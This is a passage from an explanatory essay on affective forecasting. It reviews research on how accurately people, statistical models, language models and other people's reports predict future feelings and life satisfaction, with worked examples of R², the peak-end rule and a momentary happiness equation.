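| Positive affect tomorrow | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative affect tomorrow | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
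| Positive affect next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Negative affect next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

Most of these errors are small, but people overestimated their negative affect for the next week by about two-thirds. They predicted 39.7 and reported an average of 23.7 during that week.

The errors also varied with the type of feeling. People overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be the next day, but they predicted calmer feelings, such as relaxation, about correctly or underestimated them. Much research concerns elections and football matches, which excite people, so it may make forecasts look less accurate than they are for ordinary days.

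The relative accuracy of the daily forecasts was consistent, but much of it came from people's knowledge of their own temperament. They seem to know much less about which of their days will be good. People whose forecasts of positive affect were usually ten points higher than other people's tended to feel about eight points better than others at the time. But when someone's forecast was ten points higher than usual, they felt only about 2.6 points better than usual the next day. The figures for negative affect were similar. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a correlation of about 0.3 between the ups and downs people predicted and those they remembered in the evening.

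People were better at predicting their feelings about particular events. In a second study, 69 students and Stanford alumni kept diaries for two weeks. Each morning they named the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicted, on scales from 1 to 5, how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how it had made them feel. The same rough calculation gives a correlation of nearly 0.5 here, perhaps because the event was only hours away and they knew what it was.

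In absolute terms, the diarists overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. They overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much, but made no significant error for sadness or disgust. Moeck and colleagues call the overall errors small, which they are relative to the scale. But most of the events turned out to be barely unpleasant, with an average negative rating only 0.71 above the bottom of the scale, so people expected over a fifth more unpleasantness than they felt. The evening survey began by asking whether the event had gone as expected, which may have influenced the ratings that followed.

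### Moments and memories

In the Australian study, people's forecasts of negative affect for the next day were almost six points too high compared with how they felt at the time, but about right compared with what they said in the evening. Both comparisons are valid, since people remembered more negative affect than they had reported on average through the day. Wirtz and colleagues (2003) found something similar among students on their spring holiday, who both predicted and remembered stronger pleasant and unpleasant feelings than they had during the holiday.

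One possible reason is the peak-end rule, the name psychologists give to the pattern in the cold-water and colonoscopy studies. In its simplest form it is

remembered affect = (affect at the peak + affect at the end) / 2

The rule has no term for how long the episode lasted, and people's disregard for length is called duration neglect. Suppose the woman's drive takes an hour and its unpleasantness is 2 out of 10, except for ten minutes in a traffic jam, when it is 8. The average over the hour is 3. If the jam comes in the middle, the rule gives (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. A forecast of 5 would therefore match her memory of the drive but overstate its average unpleasantness by two points. Another half-hour at 2 would increase the total unpleasantness, but the rule would still give 5.

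This rule might explain why a remembered day seems more intense than the average of its moments, but it comes from studies of short episodes and may not apply to a week, which has many peaks. Moeck and colleagues did not test it. They suggest more generally that people draw on memory both when they forecast and when they look back, so their forecasts and recollections are likely to share the same distortions.

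Duration neglect may also be partly due to how researchers ask about experiences. Levine and colleagues cite Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), who argued that when people are asked to rate a past experience, they think they are being asked about its average quality, which doesn't depend on length. This is a sensible reading, since few people asked how painful a dentist visit was would multiply the pain by the number of minutes. When Ariely and Loewenstein asked in contexts that made this reading less natural, people gave duration more weight.

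Memory can also make a wrong forecast look right. The Happier Lives Institute reports a study by Smith and colleagues (2008) of patients waiting for a kidney transplant. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher a year after the operation, but it rose by only 15. Afterwards, they remembered their quality of life before the transplant as much lower than they had rated it at the time. The improvement would therefore have seemed bigger to them than their ratings showed, giving them less reason to think they had expected too much.

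### When people expect too little

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) regard overestimation as more common than underestimation, but they recognise that underestimation occurs in cases of hunger and craving. Recent research suggests that the balance depends on whether the feeling is positive or negative. In *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, Patel and Urry (2024) collected studies from the previous few years that measured how intensely people expected to feel. In the results they list, people overestimated their negative feelings in 16 of 21 cases and underestimated them in 2. They overestimated their positive feelings in 6 of 17 cases and underestimated them in another 6.

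At least one of these underestimates is consistent with the impact bias. In that study, people underestimated how much positive feeling they would have after an election defeat, which is what we would expect if they exaggerated how bad the defeat would feel.

Christophe and Hansenne's own study contains the same confusion. They asked 295 people to predict, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), how they would feel after a personal event four weeks away, such as signing for a new home or having dinner at a mother-in-law's house. The average prediction was 6.99, and the average rating within hours of the event was 7.49. They conclude that people underestimate the intensity of their feelings about both good and bad events, and more so about bad ones. This is right for good events. But if people rate a bad event higher than they predicted, it was less bad than they feared,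 so they overestimated its impact, as people usually do.

Epley and Schroeder (2014) found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to strangers. This may be partly because a conversation on a train is a minor pleasure. Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017) proposed that the direction of the error depends on features of the event, including how large an impact people expect and how close the event seems. According to this theory, people are most prone to overestimate their reaction to an event that looks important and near, but may underestimate their reaction to one that looks trivial or remote.

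Moeck and colleagues used the theory to predict that their diarists would expect too much negative feeling and too little positive feeling, and both predictions were correct. This was only a partial test because all the events were unpleasant and due the same day, so the study could not show whether people expect too little feeling from distant or trivial events.

### Buying a house and falling ill

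An error of three points in forecasting tomorrow's feelings is weak evidence of how well people forecast their feelings about a decision that will affect them for years. Those longer-term forecasts are harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign people to marriage or kidney failure and have to wait a long time for the outcome.

In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) used a survey that repeatedly asks the same people how satisfied they are with their lives and how satisfied they expect to be in five years. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but in the long run the gain was smaller than they had predicted. The published version, whose abstract Neuroscience News reprints, limits this finding to buyers who moved mainly because of the purchase. Odermatt and Stutzer had earlier found systematic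 errors in people's predictions of their life satisfaction after other major life events.

The study measured life satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the buyers were wrong about their moods. But it avoids Levine's main criticism. The buyers predicted and later reported their satisfaction with life as a whole, and they didn't first have to imagine themselves in the new house.

Research on illness shows larger gaps. Riis and colleagues (2005) compared healthy people with people on haemodialysis, a treatment in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys no longer can. They asked both groups about their mood at intervals through the day. The Happier Lives Institute gives the results on a scale from −2 to +2. The patients' average mood was 0.7 and the healthy people's was 0.8. But the healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis, and the patients thought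 theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy.

The patients' error is more surprising because, while the healthy people were imagining a life they had never led, many of the patients must once have had working kidneys. They still overestimated how good it would feel to be well. Projection bias doesn't easily explain this, since it would lead patients to expect too little change.

Like the tenure study, this one compares different people. The patients who were well enough and willing to report their moods several times a day may have been happier than most, which would make dialysis seem easier to live with than it is. Walsh and Ayton (2009) found a similar gap for a wider range of conditions, including diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. On a scale from 1 to 9, healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 and expected people with one of these conditions to be at 3.9. People who had one rated themselves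 at 5.9.

People adapt better to some conditions than to others. Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016) found that respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although evidence suggests that people adapt better to paraplegia. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that people with a physical disability are often free to think about other things, while people with depression have it present in their thoughts much of the time. Making every forecast less extreme would therefore improve predictions about paraplegia but worsen predictions about depression.

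## How do statistical models predict how people will feel?

A statistical model can treat paraplegia and depression differently, because researchers fit it to reports from people who live with each.

### Fitting a rule and testing it

Researchers first choose an outcome they can record for many people, such as the answer to the German survey's question about life satisfaction. They then collect features, which are facts about each person that may help predict the outcome, such as age, income and health. They use the data from most of these people to find the rule that best predicts the outcome from the features, then test the rule on the rest.

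They need that last step because a flexible rule can fit its own data too closely. A decision tree predicts by sorting people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues point out in *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022) that a tree with as many end points as people would reproduce everyone's answer exactly but predict extremely badly for anyone new. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Meehl noticed that it gave an unfair advantage to some of the equations he reviewed in 1954.

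The usual score for a model is the share of variance it explains, written R²:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the model) / (total squared error of guessing the average)

Suppose three people in the test group rate their lives 5, 7 and 9, and the model predicts 6, 7 and 8. Guessing the average of 7 for everyone gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The model's squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. R² is therefore 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A model that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0.

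Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one group is much larger than the other. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent. But if 92 people in 100 are satisfied with their lives, predicting that everyone is satisfied would be 92 per cent accurate and identify no dissatisfied people. The macro F1 score guards against this by giving small groups as much weight as large ones. Predicting that everyone is satisfied would score about 48 per cent on it, compared with 73 per cent for the 2025 model.

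### Life satisfaction in large surveys

*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 study, is the most thorough test on real lives. It uses surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2010 and 2018. It fits each model to 80 per cent of a sample and tests it on the other 20 per cent.

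They compared ordinary regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, with several newer methods. The best of these was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the trees before it. Unlike a simple regression, it can capture interactions between features that nobody specified in advance, such as income mattering more to people in poor health. The table gives the R² for people whose data were not used to fit the models. The standard features are those that economists typically use, such as age, income, health and marital status. The full set has 67 variables in the American survey and about 450 in each of the others, but excludes questions about mental health and other aspects of well-being.

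| | Regression, standard features | Boosting, standard features | Regression, full set | Boosting, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Knowing more about people evidently improves predictions much more than using a more complex algorithm. With the full set of variables, boosting scores only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than regression, though dropping every health variable lowers the regression's score by only 0.02 to 0.04. The most useful features were also broadly the same across methods, namely health, relationships, money and, where the survey measured it, personality.

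An R² of 0.3 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 2 points, and a model with an R² of 0.3 reduces it to about 1.7. The commuting equation predicted that the woman with the job offer would lose only 0.13 points, so her satisfaction next year will depend mostly on other things. The 0.13 can still be a sound estimate, because researchers can measure a small average difference quite precisely across thousands of commuters even when they can't predict any one commuter's score.

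The models also predict differences between people better than they predict how one person's feelings change from year to year. In the 2022 version, Oparina and colleagues combined all the years of the German and British surveys and split each feature into a person's long-run average and each year's difference from that average. Almost all the most important features were the averages. The exception was whether health limited someone's activities, for which yearly changes also mattered. In the Australian study, people's own forecasts had a similar weakness.

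In the American data, models explained between 42 and 46 per cent of the variance in negative affect on the previous day, but only 26 to 30 per cent for positive affect. Health predicted affect even better than it predicted life satisfaction, which is a judgement rather than a feeling. Income was not among the most important features. The figure for negative affect may be high partly because one of its four components was physical pain, which health would predict almost automatically.

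### What the models miss

No model could reach an R² of 1, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. When researchers ask people about their life satisfaction twice, the answers have a correlation of about 0.59. Oparina and colleagues treat this as the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain. The remaining 41 per cent would come from passing moods, a wish to give a respectable answer and other influences at the time of the interview.

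By that estimate, a model with an R² of 0.3 explains about half of the explainable variance, and another 29 per cent of the total variance is stable but unexplained. Some of that probably reflects facts that no survey asks about, such as a feud with a brother. Some may reflect facts that the survey records too crudely, since "married" covers both happy and miserable marriages. Some may have nothing to do with how people's lives are going, because a person who never scores anything above 8 will keep that habit on both occasions, which makes the explainable share look larger than it is.

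These models also had an easier task than a forecaster, because they predicted people's life satisfaction from other answers in the same round of the survey, including their current health, job and income. The woman with the job offer needs to know how she will feel in a year, by which time she may have become ill or met a partner.

An earlier project shows how much harder it is to predict years ahead. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams of researchers used thousands of facts about several thousand American children, from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and the family's material hardship. The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a simple regression with four features. None of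 the outcomes was a feeling, so the result bears only indirectly on well-being, but it suggests that detailed records and many competing methods don't guarantee good long-range predictions.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Facts such as income and marital status can't explain why someone is happier at three o'clock than at two. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tried to predict changes on that scale. They had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100. The equation that best explained the ratings was

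happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each sum Σ runs over every trial j from the first to the latest, t. The other symbols are:

- CRⱼ is the certain reward, the sum the person received on trial j if she took the safe option. It is zero if she gambled.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, the average of its two outcomes. It is zero if she took the safe option.
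- RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value. It is also zero if she took the safe option.
- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights for how strongly each kind of event affects her.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The contribution of each trial shrinks by this factor with every trial that follows.

A hypothetical player has a baseline of 50, weights of 5, 4 and 8, and a γ of 0.6. These numbers are invented, although 0.6 is close to the average that Rutledge and colleagues found, and they also found a larger weight for prediction errors than for expected values. The player first takes a guaranteed £1. She then gambles twice on an even chance of £2 or nothing, winning once and losing once.

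| Trial | Event | CR | EV | RPE | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes £1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | Gambles and wins £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 65 |
| 3 | Gambles and wins nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 | 55 |

After the third trial, the certain reward is two trials old and contributes 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The two expected values contribute 4 × (0.6 + 1) = 6.4, and the two prediction errors contribute 8 × (0.6 − 1) = −3.2. Adding these to the baseline gives 50 + 1.8 + 6.4 − 3.2 = 55. She is no happier than she was after the first trial, although she now has £3 instead of £1.

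Similarly, participants in the experiment started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were not reliably happier at the end. In the equation, money received five trials ago has only about 8 per cent of the effect of money just received. Happiness also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Winning nothing makes them happier if they could have lost £2, and less happy if they could have won £2.

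High expectations affect happiness in two opposite ways. In the example, raising a gamble's expected value by £1 adds 4 points through the expectation but subtracts 8 by making any given outcome more disappointing. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that passengers warned of an even chance of a six-hour flight delay could be pleased to learn that the delay is one hour. They add that lowering people's expectations also makes them less happy while they wait for the outcome.

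The equation explained 47 per cent of the variance in a typical participant's ratings when the researchers fitted its weights to those same ratings. When they used the weights from this experiment to predict ratings in three others, the median was just over 23 per cent, about half as much. The second figure is a fairer measure of how well the equation would predict a stranger's happiness.

The general pattern seems robust. Rutledge and colleagues found it again among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones, and Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed it in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a replication with the analysis planned in advance. But the model leaves out some influences on happiness. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) showed that a partner's winnings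 also matter, and that unequal outcomes lower average happiness even for the person who gets more.

The role of money itself is also in doubt. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) designed a game in which the size of an option's prize was unrelated to its chance of winning. Players' happiness depended on how surprising a win was, not on whether the prize was larger than expected. These two kinds of surprise were hard to separate in the original game.

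The equation doesn't show that the woman with the job offer will enjoy her pay rise only until she expects it. Rutledge and colleagues do connect their results with people's tendency to adapt to lasting changes, but their participants won and lost a few pounds over a short session, and a forgetting factor measured in trials can't be converted into months of motorway commuting.

### Predictions from video

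Both kinds of model need someone to put a person's circumstances into numbers first. Researchers have also trained models to predict feelings directly from pictures and words. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected about 61,000 silent video clips, each around 14 seconds long, and had about 13 people say which of 27 emotions each clip made them feel. The best model's top choice was among the three strongest emotions for 69 per cent of new clips. Random guessing would achieve 11 per cent, and always answering "amusement" would achieve 36 per cent.

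In another test, models predicted which of two clips viewers would find more pleasant. The best model was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was close to the 90 per cent that Mazeika and colleagues got from a rule that used the emotions viewers had reported. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight of nine people agreed, so the model was not tested on pairs that caused more disagreement.

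These models are now mainly of historical interest, but any successor trained on pooled reactions will also predict only how viewers in general respond. A clip that most people find funny may distress someone whose brother died in a similar accident. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their annotations do not represent individuals or a broad range of cultures, and discourage using them in working products.

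### Language models and life satisfaction

A language model can make a prediction about an individual from a written description, without any special training. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on World Values Survey responses from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers into a short profile that included age, education, health, country and sense of freedom. They then asked each model to predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

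The language models were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people in the same survey, while the language models had only the profile and their training. Developers have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones, so the pattern of the errors is more informative than their size, which may be out of date.

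The models made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. Regression had the same weakness to a lesser degree, because uncertain predictions tend to fall near the middle. The predictions are therefore least accurate for the people whom a doctor or a government would most want to find.

The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjusting for income, health and other personal characteristics, actual average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly fell within half a point of the United States. Although every profile named the person's country, the models failed to predict the high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and underestimated how dissatisfied people were in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Most of the models made larger errors for countries that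 were poorer and had less internet access. We would expect this if the models had learned mainly from text written in rich countries.

Some of the errors were about how much different factors affect satisfaction. In the survey, income made a bigger difference in poorer countries, but in the models' predictions its effect was nearly the same everywhere. The models gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and too much to unemployment and poor health, and three of the four gave too much weight to education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models rely on how often people write about these things together. People often discuss education publicly as a mark of success, so a model may link it to satisfaction more strongly than the survey data support.

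To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers. One set reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life, and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers then asked about people in other invented circumstances, such as having an ancient dragon as a pet. In three of the four models, predictions shifted gradually from one extreme to the other as the wording moved from unicorns towards dinosaurs. Because invented circumstances have no right answer, the experiment can't show how often relying on similar wording leads to mistakes. But it suggests that a prediction about an unfamiliar kind of life may depend on which other descriptions its wording resembles.

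When the researchers told one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the survey results but remained too high. Its predictions also changed for countries the researchers had not mentioned, including some in Latin America.

A profile of a few lines leaves out most of what makes someone an individual, so some researchers build "digital twins", which are language models given a long record of one person's answers and asked to respond as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Most of that survey concerns attitudes and circumstances,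 so a twin could do well on it and still predict poorly how the person will feel after changing jobs.

### Why a good prediction can mislead a chooser

Even if a model perfectly predicts the life satisfaction of parents and of childless people, the difference between the two predictions may not be how much a child would change the satisfaction of someone deciding whether to have one. People don't become parents at random. Those who do may have been more satisfied to begin with, or may be the people who enjoy children most.

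The table shows how satisfied four invented people would be with children and without them.

| | With children | Without children | Effect of children | Has children? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 7 | +1 | Yes |
| Bill | 8 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Carol | 5 | 6 | −1 | No |
| Dan | 4 | 6 | −2 | No |

A survey would record 8 for Anna and Bill and 6 for Carol and Dan. A rule that predicts 8 for parents and 6 for everyone else therefore has an R² of 1. If Dan relies on it, he will expect a child to raise his satisfaction from 6 to 8, but it would actually fall to 4.

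Children raised the parents' satisfaction by half a point on average, which explains only part of the two-point gap between parents and childless people. The other point and a half is there because the parents, Anna and Bill, would have averaged 7.5 even without children, compared with 6 for Carol and Dan. Across all four people, children would lower satisfaction by half a point on average.

Testing the rule on new people would not expose the problem, because they too would have chosen whether to have children. Adding features might help if they record why people choose as they do, but others can distort the estimated effect of having children. If the model includes how well people sleep, it compares parents and childless people who sleep equally well, and so leaves out one of the ways children affect their parents. Stutzer and Frey left out income for a related reason. Someone who only wants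 accurate predictions has no reason to leave out sleep or income.

The same caution applies to the features that Oparina and colleagues found most useful. They measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values among people and seeing how much worse the predictions became. This measures how much the model relies on the feature, not how much anyone's satisfaction would rise if the feature changed, and they describe their analysis as correlational. They also found that satisfaction stopped rising with household income above about €50,000 a year in Germany and £40,000 in Britain, after adjusting for household size. This finding compares richer people with poorer people, not the same person before and after becoming richer, so even if the woman with the job offer already earns more than that, it doesn't show that the pay rise would be worthless to her.

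Stutzer and Frey compare each person with herself over time, which removes any initial advantage in happiness that stays constant, but not one that changes. For instance, if a couple decides to have a child during an unusually good year and becomes less happy when that year ends, the child may seem to be the cause.

Random assignment, as in the dormitory lottery, removes both kinds of head start. But nobody can assign children at random, and an experiment that did would measure only the average effect. In the example, that average is a loss of half a point, which is not the right figure for any of the four. Dan needs the effect on people like him, who may be too few to study.

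*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing correlational models with causal ones built from long records of each person's goals, actions and feelings. The method has not yet been tested. Such records could help predict how someone will feel about choices they make repeatedly, such as whether to drive to work or take the train. But a person can become a parent for the first time only once, so their record could never show both how they feel after having a child and how they would have felt without one.

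## Do models and other people's reports predict better than we do ourselves?

Someone who has never had a child has no record of her own to consult, but she can ask a parent. Surrogation means predicting one's own reaction from the report of someone who has already had the experience, called a surrogate. It is close to the simplest possible model-based prediction, since it uses one person's data and assumes that everyone else will feel the same. The surrogate doesn't have to imagine the event, so focalism and immune neglect don't distort the report, but the person asking may react differently from the surrogate.

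### One stranger's report

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues tested surrogation on speed dates. Undergraduate women each spent five minutes with one of eight male students. Beforehand, some of them saw the man's photograph and a short profile listing details such as his height, home town and favourite film. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then saw the information she had missed, went on the date and rated it. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that forecasting errors were 49 per cent smaller among women who had seen only the other woman's rating than among those who had seen the photograph and profile.

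The experiment was small. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports 33 women, while the paper's abstract reports 25. The other eight were probably the first to date each man, so they supplied ratings but made no forecasts. Every woman saw the earlier rating before her date, which may have influenced how much she enjoyed the date or how she rated it afterwards. Either effect would make the earlier rating look more accurate than it was.

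In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, which they believed a fellow student would use to classify them as personality type A (positive), B (neutral) or C (negative). Half of them read descriptions of all three types before predicting how they would feel about the result. The other half knew only how another student had felt about being classified as a C. The researchers then told everyone that they were a C, a type described as having partners who tend to leave them for someone more suitable. This time, having the other student's report instead of the descriptions reduced the prediction error by 63 per cent.

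Most participants thought descriptions were more useful than reports. After their dates, 75 per cent of the women thought the profile would have helped them predict their enjoyment more accurately than the report, and 84 per cent thought a profile would do so for a future date with a different man. Another 63 students, who had only heard about the personality experiment, also expected the descriptions to work better.

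An earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson suggests why knowing about an event can be less useful than it seems. Volunteers received a prize, did a tedious task and reported how they felt. New participants, who knew they would get the prize and do the task, then predicted how they would feel. They predicted badly if they knew what the prize was, but well if they knew only how an earlier volunteer had felt. The earlier volunteer's report already reflected the tedium of the task, which people picturing the prize apparently forgot to take into account.

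### What people do with a report

Outside a laboratory, people who hear how an event made someone feel usually know something about the event too. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested whether a report still helps when people have both kinds of information. They asked people to imagine being diagnosed with an illness and to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be after living with it for a year. The first study had 591 participants. One group read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Another learned only that ten people with "this condition" had an average happiness of 6.5, which was the real figure for a sample of kidney patients. A third group got both the description and the average.

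| Information | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 |
| Description and patients' happiness | 4.36 |
| Patients' happiness only | 5.69 |

The patients' figure improved the predictions, but by much less when people had also read about dialysis. People's existing ideas about kidney disease might have explained this, so Walsh and Ayton invented an illness called piciloma and varied the reported happiness of its sufferers. Raising the reported happiness from 3 to 7 raised people's predictions by 1.9 points when they knew nothing else about the illness, but by only 0.8 when they had read a short list of symptoms. In a further study, Walsh and Ayton said that the average came from 1,000 patients instead of ten. People gave it no more weight, though it would have been far more reliable.

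None of these people became ill, so Walsh and Ayton could not check the predictions against how the participants later felt. They treated the patients' average as the right answer, which assumes that surrogates are a good guide. Their studies are good evidence that people discount other people's reports, but not that discounting them is a mistake.

Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, examined three common beliefs about which information best predicts our own reactions: that a description is more useful than another person's reaction, that a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's, and that a friend's opinion of what we will like is more useful than the friend's own reaction. According to the paper's subtitle, asking a stranger "can be as good as asking a friend". Researchers funded by the National Science Foundation also reported that people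 thought friends' reactions were a better guide than strangers', although the two were equally useful. They found that people in a Korean sample made too little use of other people's reactions.

### Recommenders, friends and clinicians

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) also casts doubt on the third belief, that our friends know what we will like. It compared how well recommender systems and people predicted which jokes someone would find funny. The systems, which predict a person's tastes from people's ratings, did better than strangers, friends and family.

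*It's No Joke* (Gerdeman, 2020) describes a test with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, most of whom had known each other for over five years. An algorithm picked the funnier jokes slightly more often than people did, 61 per cent of the time compared with 57 per cent. If guessing would be right half the time, neither did very well. Because the people were predicting someone else's amusement, the test doesn't show that a recommender would beat a person's forecast of her own. That would be hard to test with jokes, since she can't judge a joke without hearing it.

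Meehl's comparisons of judges and rules also concerned predictions about other people. Of the 136 comparisons that Grove and Meehl later counted, the rule did better in 64, the judge did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 64. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues estimated the average advantage of rules at about 10 per cent. This advantage arises partly because rules give the same answer whenever they get the same facts, whereas a judge may weigh school grades heavily one day and hardly at all another.

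Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had material from an interview. Something similar happened when Walsh and Ayton's participants read about dialysis. In both cases people had more information but apparently focused on the vivid details and neglected the statistics. The clinical studies are better evidence about how people combine information than about the value of a person's private knowledge of herself.

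### Following the crowd or following similar people

A recommender can average everybody's ratings or give more weight to people whose tastes resemble the user's. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) illustrates the choice with Sofia, who is deciding between two superhero films. Her friend Bob has given the same marks as she has to the three films they have both rated. He gives *Fantastic Four* 2.5 out of 5 and *Batman* 2, so she will see *Fantastic Four* if she copies him. Her five friends, including Bob, give *Fantastic Four* 2.6 on average and *Batman* 3.2, so she will see *Batman* if she follows the group.

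Bob's taste seems very close to Sofia's, but three films are little evidence. To find out how much shared experience people need, Analytis and colleagues ran simulations on the ratings that 14,000 people had given to the same 100 jokes. They put each person in turn in Sofia's position, hid some of that person's ratings and tried various ways of predicting them from other people's ratings.

For almost everyone who had rated only a few jokes, the best strategy was to follow the average of the whole group, even though tastes differed. With so few shared ratings, people who looked similar were often similar only by chance. People who had rated more jokes could do better by relying mostly on those whose tastes matched their own, though the number of ratings they needed first varied a great deal. People with unusual tastes gained most from finding similar others, while for some people with mainstream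 tastes the group average remained as good as any other strategy, however many jokes they had rated.

It is easy to find people who share your taste in jokes, because anyone can rate a hundred of them in an afternoon. Hardly anyone has enough jobs or marriages to learn whose reactions resemble their own, so for decisions that big, the average reaction of a large group will usually be the safer guide.

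### Where the errors come from

These results fit together better if we split a person's enjoyment of something into four parts:

enjoyment = personal level + item quality + personal match + noise

The personal level is how much someone enjoys things in general. Item quality is how much people in general enjoy a particular thing. The personal match is how far someone's liking for that thing differs from what we would expect from their personal level and the item's quality. For example, a cheerful woman might hate a popular musical because she can't bear people bursting into song. Noise is anything specific to the occasion, such as a headache.

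As an invented example, suppose enjoyment runs from 0 to 100, and the variances of personal level, personal match and noise are 100, 100 and 50. If the woman predicts her enjoyment of a film from a stranger's report of his, the film's quality adds nothing to the error because it affects them both equally. The other three parts differ between them, so the variance of the error is 2 × (100 + 100 + 50) = 500. Its square root gives a typical error of about 22 points.

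If she averages the reports of twenty strangers, their peculiarities mostly cancel out and contribute 250/20 = 12.5, while her own still contribute 250. The total is 262.5, and its square root gives a typical error of about 16 points. Asking a million strangers would barely reduce that error further.

Her own forecast can reflect her temperament and tastes, but it may be biased. If she predicts 15 points too high on average, and her errors vary around that with a standard deviation of 15, her typical error is √(15² + 15²), or about 21 points. With these numbers, she does slightly better than one stranger and clearly worse than twenty.

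| Basis for the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One stranger's report | 22 |
| Her own forecast | 21 |
| One report from a friend with similar tastes | 20 |
| Average of twenty strangers' reports | 16 |
| The same, adjusted for everyone's personal level | 13 |
| Her own rating of the same thing last time | 10 |

The friend in the table has a personal match that correlates 0.5 with hers, a considerable similarity, but the friend's report is only two points better than a stranger's. An experiment could easily miss such a small difference, which may be why friends and strangers have seemed equally useful. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (2018) gives a theoretical model of when consulting a crowd improves people's predictions of their own enjoyment. Analytis and colleagues report that data on music and short films supported the model's predictions.

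Other numbers would change the order. Gilbert and colleagues write, in an extract reproduced in a blog post (Bownds, 2009), that surrogation predicts better when people differ little and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. They add that nobody knows which is more typical of everyday life. For one stranger's report to halve an error of 21 points, as it roughly halved the error on the speed dates, the three variances would have to total no more than about 60. Either the women's reactions to a given man were already very similar, or they became more similar because everyone had seen the earlier rating.

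### Predicting who is liked and who suits whom

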